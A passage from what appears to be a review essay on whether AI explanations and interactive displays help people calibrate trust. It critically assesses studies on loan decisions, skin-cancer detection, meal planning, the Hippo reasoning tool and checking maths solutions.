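Reliance on the AI changed much more. Every group with explanations switched to the AI's answer more often than the group without them, and was worse at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong. Users of the language-model chat were the worst at this, even though they spent the longest on the task. Their final decisions were no more accurate than anyone else's, and every group would have done better by accepting all the AI's predictions.

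The figures for how often people held firm against the AI's wrong predictions are rough, because there were only three such predictions and some people will have agreed with them from the start. The language-model chat was also added later and was not in the preregistered plan. Still, the fall from 57% to between 11% and 29% is large.

He and colleagues attribute it to an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do, but they didn't measure this illusion directly. Another possibility is that the explanations gave people little to check, like the highlighted words in Zhang and colleagues' biography experiment. Asking more questions gave people more information about the AI, but not about whether the applicant would repay.

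### Stating the model's limits

An interface can also show people in advance when an AI is likely to fail. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with a preregistered experiment in which 418 people in the UK evaluated an AI for detecting skin cancer. In each of 15 cases, participants saw a photograph of a mole or other lesion, a score for how likely it was to be melanoma, a reliability score, and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. They then rated how much they trusted the prediction and how accurate they thought it was.

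The researchers tested five versions of the introduction. One group saw no examples. The second saw two predictions the AI was confident about, the third saw two it was unsure about, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction even though the skin was the same.

Only the warning in the fifth introduction had a reliable effect, and only on ratings of individual cases. Scores on a general trust questionnaire did not differ reliably once the researchers controlled for people's existing tendency to trust AI and other background factors. Whether the examples were confident or unsure made no difference.

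Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introductions they had read beforehand. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the AI was more accurate in some sets than in others. The set they saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance. The introductions explained only about another 3%.

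Those percentages exaggerate how much people learned from the cases. Suppose everyone gave every prediction a trust rating of 70 out of 100, and the AI was right 60% of the time in one set of cases and 80% in another. Trust would be 10 points too high in the first set and 10 too low in the second, so the difference between sets would explain all of the variation in calibration even though nobody had learned anything from the cases. The set of cases explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introductions explained a further 5.4%.

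Calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned the correct diagnoses. They also gave almost the same ratings for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. Participants weren't asked to accept or reject a prediction, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have helped anyone catch a mistake.

### Comparing display formats

In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) compared six displays for an AI that helps people with diabetes plan meals. The displays were a written explanation, a picture of what the AI had focused on, confidence levels, a box for people's own confidence, questions from the AI, and a chart of how well the AI and the person had done so far. Eighteen people used each display. For each of 20 questions, they answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then the display.

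Most of the favourable results come from questionnaires before and after the session. Ratings of the system's reliability rose from 4.72 to 5.56 among people with written explanations and from 5.28 to 6.00 among people with pictures. Trust fell slightly in both groups, though not significantly. Every group had a display, so practice or familiarity could account for the higher ratings. The ratings also don't show that people caught more mistakes.

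The paper reports its accuracy results inconsistently. Its summary lists written explanations, confidence levels and the performance chart as formats that significantly improved decisions. The results section reports significant improvements for pictures and confidence levels and a borderline one for the chart, but then lists pictures among the formats with no significant effect. Only confidence levels are consistently reported as a significant improvement.

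The clearest finding is that people gave up right answers about as readily as wrong ones. When they began with the right choice and the AI was wrong, they ended up wrong in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When they began with the wrong choice and the AI was right, they ended up right in 200 of 481 (42%). These figures combine all six groups, so they don't show whether any display helped.

### Does interactivity calibrate trust?

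Researchers often say that interactive explanations produce calibrated trust. Sunny (2025) makes this claim in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* after an experiment with loan decisions. Trust averaged 4.22 out of 5 among people who could query the AI and 2.98 among people who had no explanation. Only 15 people took part, divided among four kinds of explanation.

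The larger problem is that trust can rise without becoming better calibrated. Participants used two AIs, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Calibrated trust would have been clearly higher for the first, but the reported averages combine the two, so they don't show whether it was. Sunny also observes that people were more accepting of the less accurate AI when they could interpret or challenge its reasoning, which suggests that the explanations made a bad system easier to trust.

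Interactive displays of a language model's reasoning have similarly improved how people feel. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a tool that turns a long reasoning trace into a branching diagram. Users can add, edit or delete parts of the diagram before the model answers, and Hippo sometimes pauses and prompts them for details about their circumstances. Sixteen people used both Hippo and an editable plain-text trace to think through everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food.

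On seven-point scales, people felt more in control with Hippo (5.75 compared with 4.19) and more aware of the model's assumptions (6.25 compared with 4.69). They also felt more confident about their decision, but were not significantly more cautious about the answer. Seven became more cautious and seven became less cautious, including one who trusted the final answer to reflect their feedback. The dilemmas had no right answer, so the study couldn't measure whether people caught wrong answers.

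People also lost patience with long traces. Users soon tired of an early version of Hippo that stopped at every step for confirmation. The researchers changed it to stop only where the user's input seemed useful, and removed near-duplicate questions because those frustrated people too. Even in the final version, participants rarely edited anything unless Hippo prompted them. One felt that a model that had to check with them so often was "not that good". Another person, who later used Hippo for a neuroscience question, got the gist halfway through and wanted to skip to the answer.

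Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, measured whether people found mistakes in worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Each of the 125 participants checked ten solutions, judging whether each was right and, if not, identifying the faulty step. One group read the solutions as ordinary text. The other three used interactive versions that kept the problem in view, gave each quantity its own colour and let people move through the steps.

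| Format | Error detection | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

People found more errors in less time, so these displays seem to have made checking easier and more effective. The researchers changed the colours, layout and interactivity together, so the gain may come more from the colours and layout than from the interactivity. They drew the solutions from a pool of 450 faulty and 50 sound ones, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms. The participants also knew they were supposed to look for mistakes, as in the experiment by Park and colleagues, whereas most people in the Hippo study said they rarely or never read reasoning traces.

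The loan experiment by He and colleagues also measured how people dealt with wrong answers, and interactive explanations made them worse at it. The two tasks differ in what people could check. Anyone who knows that a bathroom floor has ten tiles along one side can see that a solution using 12 is wrong, and colouring the number makes it easier to find. People can't look up a loan applicant's future, and the explanations only described how the AI had weighed the facts. A button that opens the garage's estimate at the disputed line would probably help an insurance clerk catch more errors than a chatbot that can discuss the AI's reasons.
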